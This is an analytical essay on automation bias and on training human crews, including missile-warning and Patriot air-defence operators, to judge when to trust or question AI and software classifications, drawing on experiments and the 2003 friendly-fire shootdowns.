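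Experience in the job only partly protects people from a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors judging teaching decisions got 66 per cent of answers wrong when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public.

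*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal of such training as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A better display doesn't necessarily achieve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw only the AI's overall advice relied on it appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials, compared with 66.9 per cent for people who also saw its separate parts and explanations. But the second group did better only because it followed the AI more often, and it was no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

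The AI in that experiment was right in 75 per cent of trials, so anyone who had obeyed it every time would have beaten both groups. Commanders who score a warning crew only on how often it is right may likewise reward obedience. They would need a separate score for cases where the software is wrong.

### What a deadline does

Time pressure seems to make people rely on the machine a little more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. The weight they gave the advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Participants with more professional experience gave the advice less weight.

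Other findings conflict on how extra time affects people's use of AI advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites research in which people who had enough time after receiving AI advice followed it less blindly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to change their first answer to the AI's. Both could be true, because extra time lets people reconsider the advice or their own answer, and changing an answer is sometimes right.

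When people see the AI's advice also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before making up their minds. That would suit a warning crew with three minutes, but similar average accuracy is little evidence of how the crew would do in the rare case in which the AI is wrong. One officer could read the sensors before seeing the software's classification while another started with the classification. Nobody seems to have tested this with warning crews.

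High stakes might make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over AI-supported diagnoses when the stakes were higher, although their trust in the AI was about the same. A warning crew might also want to take longer but not have the time.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a deadline and a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer.

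| Participants who saw AI advice | How often they changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Moderate background, at the peak | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| No practice rounds correct | Over 25% |
| All practice rounds correct | 18% |

Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, while people who know a lot see its limits. If so, a short introduction to AI could make a president or an officer more likely to defer to it. But they compared people who already differed in background rather than training anyone in AI, so those who knew the most may have differed in other ways too.

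Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right, so a separate analysis of whether people changed in the right direction is more useful. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests knowledge can help people judge the advice, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

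Participants with perfect practice scores also paid attention to how well tested the AI was. They changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for an AI described as extensively tested and 16 per cent for one still in testing. Participants with low scores made little distinction between the two. People who can do the task themselves may therefore be better at deciding when to accept help, which gives missile-warning crews a good reason to keep practising without the software.

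### What Patriot crews had learned to do

The clearest military case is Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it, had apparently failed without the crew knowing. The Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

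The Patriot operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so in that sense the training had worked.

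Inadequate training was only one of the causes. The classification criteria were too broad, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Better-trained operators might have hesitated, but they would still have lacked much of the information they needed.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference caused the radar to show a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor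 hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, writes instead that the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he led the Army's later research on the human causes. Newdick adds that two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile. The operators mistook these repeated errors for independent confirmation and, according to Newdick, became increasingly confident.

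Agreement between AI systems can have a similar effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10 per cent. Drills for warning crews should therefore include cases in which several displays agree because they share a fault.

Patriot was much better at the task its crews had practised. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and succeeded at least eight times. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. An Army briefing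 reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let operators' skill at tracking everything else decline.

#### What changed afterwards

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought these changes were not enough, because courses were not much longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. He criticised "rote drills" that tested whether crews could complete a procedure rather than whether they understood what the system was doing.

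Later tests support him. In 2005 and 2006, a unit preparing to test new Patriot software finished its training without meeting its performance objectives, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. In 2013, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

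Hawley says the Army never fully tried training people to question a machine, so this record doesn't prove that such training fails. It can't show that the changes worked either, because the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its approval after the second shootdown, and any later improvement might come from that restriction. Hawley himself thinks people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that simulators can't easily prepare them for extreme situations.

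### How often should the machine fail in a drill?

If trainees have to experience a failure to learn from it, instructors have to insert errors into exercises rather than wait for them to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI classifier makes one error in every 1,000 cases and a crew runs 200 scenarios a year. The chance that the crew sees at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Even after five years, the crew would have about a 37 per cent chance of never having seen one.

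Inserting too many software errors into drills would teach crews needless distrust. Suppose the crew checks every classification by hand, its check is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the software's. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 cases, first on live duty and then in drills where instructors make the software wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| | Live duty | Drills |
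|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, and the crew notices | 98 | 4,900 |
| Software right, but the crew wrongly disagrees | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| Share of disagreements in which the crew is right | About 5% | About 72% |

The crew would learn in the drills that it is usually right when it disagrees with the software, but on live duty the crew would usually be wrong. A crew that kept up the habit of overruling the software could dismiss a real attack. People can already be too reluctant to accept good advice. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from the AI, more than twice the rate at which it misled them.

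Inserting fewer errors would help, but at a realistic rate the crew would hardly see any. It would be better to train crews to respond to a disagreement by looking for a third piece of evidence, such as the raw data from another sensor, and reporting their doubt in the meantime. That habit is right whether the software fails once in 20 cases or once in 1,000. Instructors should also tell crews that the failure rate, like the number of simulated attacks, is artificial.

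Ten inserted errors in 200 scenarios would mean about one every five weeks. Because the benefit in the experiments was so specific, they should include missed launches, false attacks and shared faults, with no warning of which type comes next.

### What would carry over to a nuclear alert

Practice would probably help much more with some parts of a nuclear alert than with others. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested the whole task.

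| Part of the task | Best evidence that practice would carry over | Main gap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the procedure | The steps in drills and in a real alert are nearly the same | Skills fade, and leaders rarely practise | Fairly strong |
| Coping with stress | Trials in which people performed better under pressure, once in a real aircraft | The stress was far milder | Moderate |
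| Checking the machine | Bahner and colleagues' trainees, who caught the kind of failure they had met before | Small samples, and little help with other failures | Limited |
| Deciding to wait | Indirect evidence about how people choose between options | No comparison of trained and untrained leaders | Very weak |

*From 911 to Hospital* cites research that supports the order of the first two rows. Under high stress, people still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance and communication got worse, and they remembered less of the case. So a president might use the code card correctly but forget what the general said about the radar.

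Checking the machine could move up the table if crews turned part of it into a procedure. "Be sceptical" is hard to remember under stress, but crews can overlearn a step such as "read out what each sensor shows before giving the software's classification". This step also fits Skitka's finding that people weigh the evidence fairly well once they have it in front of them. It would take a few seconds out of three minutes, and an officer could still read the sensor data aloud without thinking about it.

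Waiting can also be partly procedural. Instructors could have drilled the Patriot crew of March 2003 to hold fire until the track became clearer. A warning crew can practise reporting "not yet confirmed" until a second sensor responds. Practice can make waiting familiar to a president without showing that it is right. The failure of 2 April also suggests that people should practise ending a pause, because the Patriot officer did not realise, or forgot, what his order would do.

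The strongest pessimistic case is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." The physicians' trial and the Patriot tests fit that conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, which is a reason to expect worse automation bias in a nuclear alert.

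The best reply to the pessimists is that training can reduce an error without preventing it. In an experiment Manzey himself co-authored, experiencing failures cut the share of people who overlooked the first one from 80 to 18 per cent. Prompts and general instructions do little, and a 20-hour course does not make people immune, but being caught out by a particular failure seems to teach people to watch for it. The pessimists are right that this leaves too many errors to rely on one trained crew. If two crews each missed 18 per cent of such failures independently, both would miss only about 3 per cent. That independence requires separate sensors or software, since adding a second crew member watching the same screen made no difference in Skitka's study.
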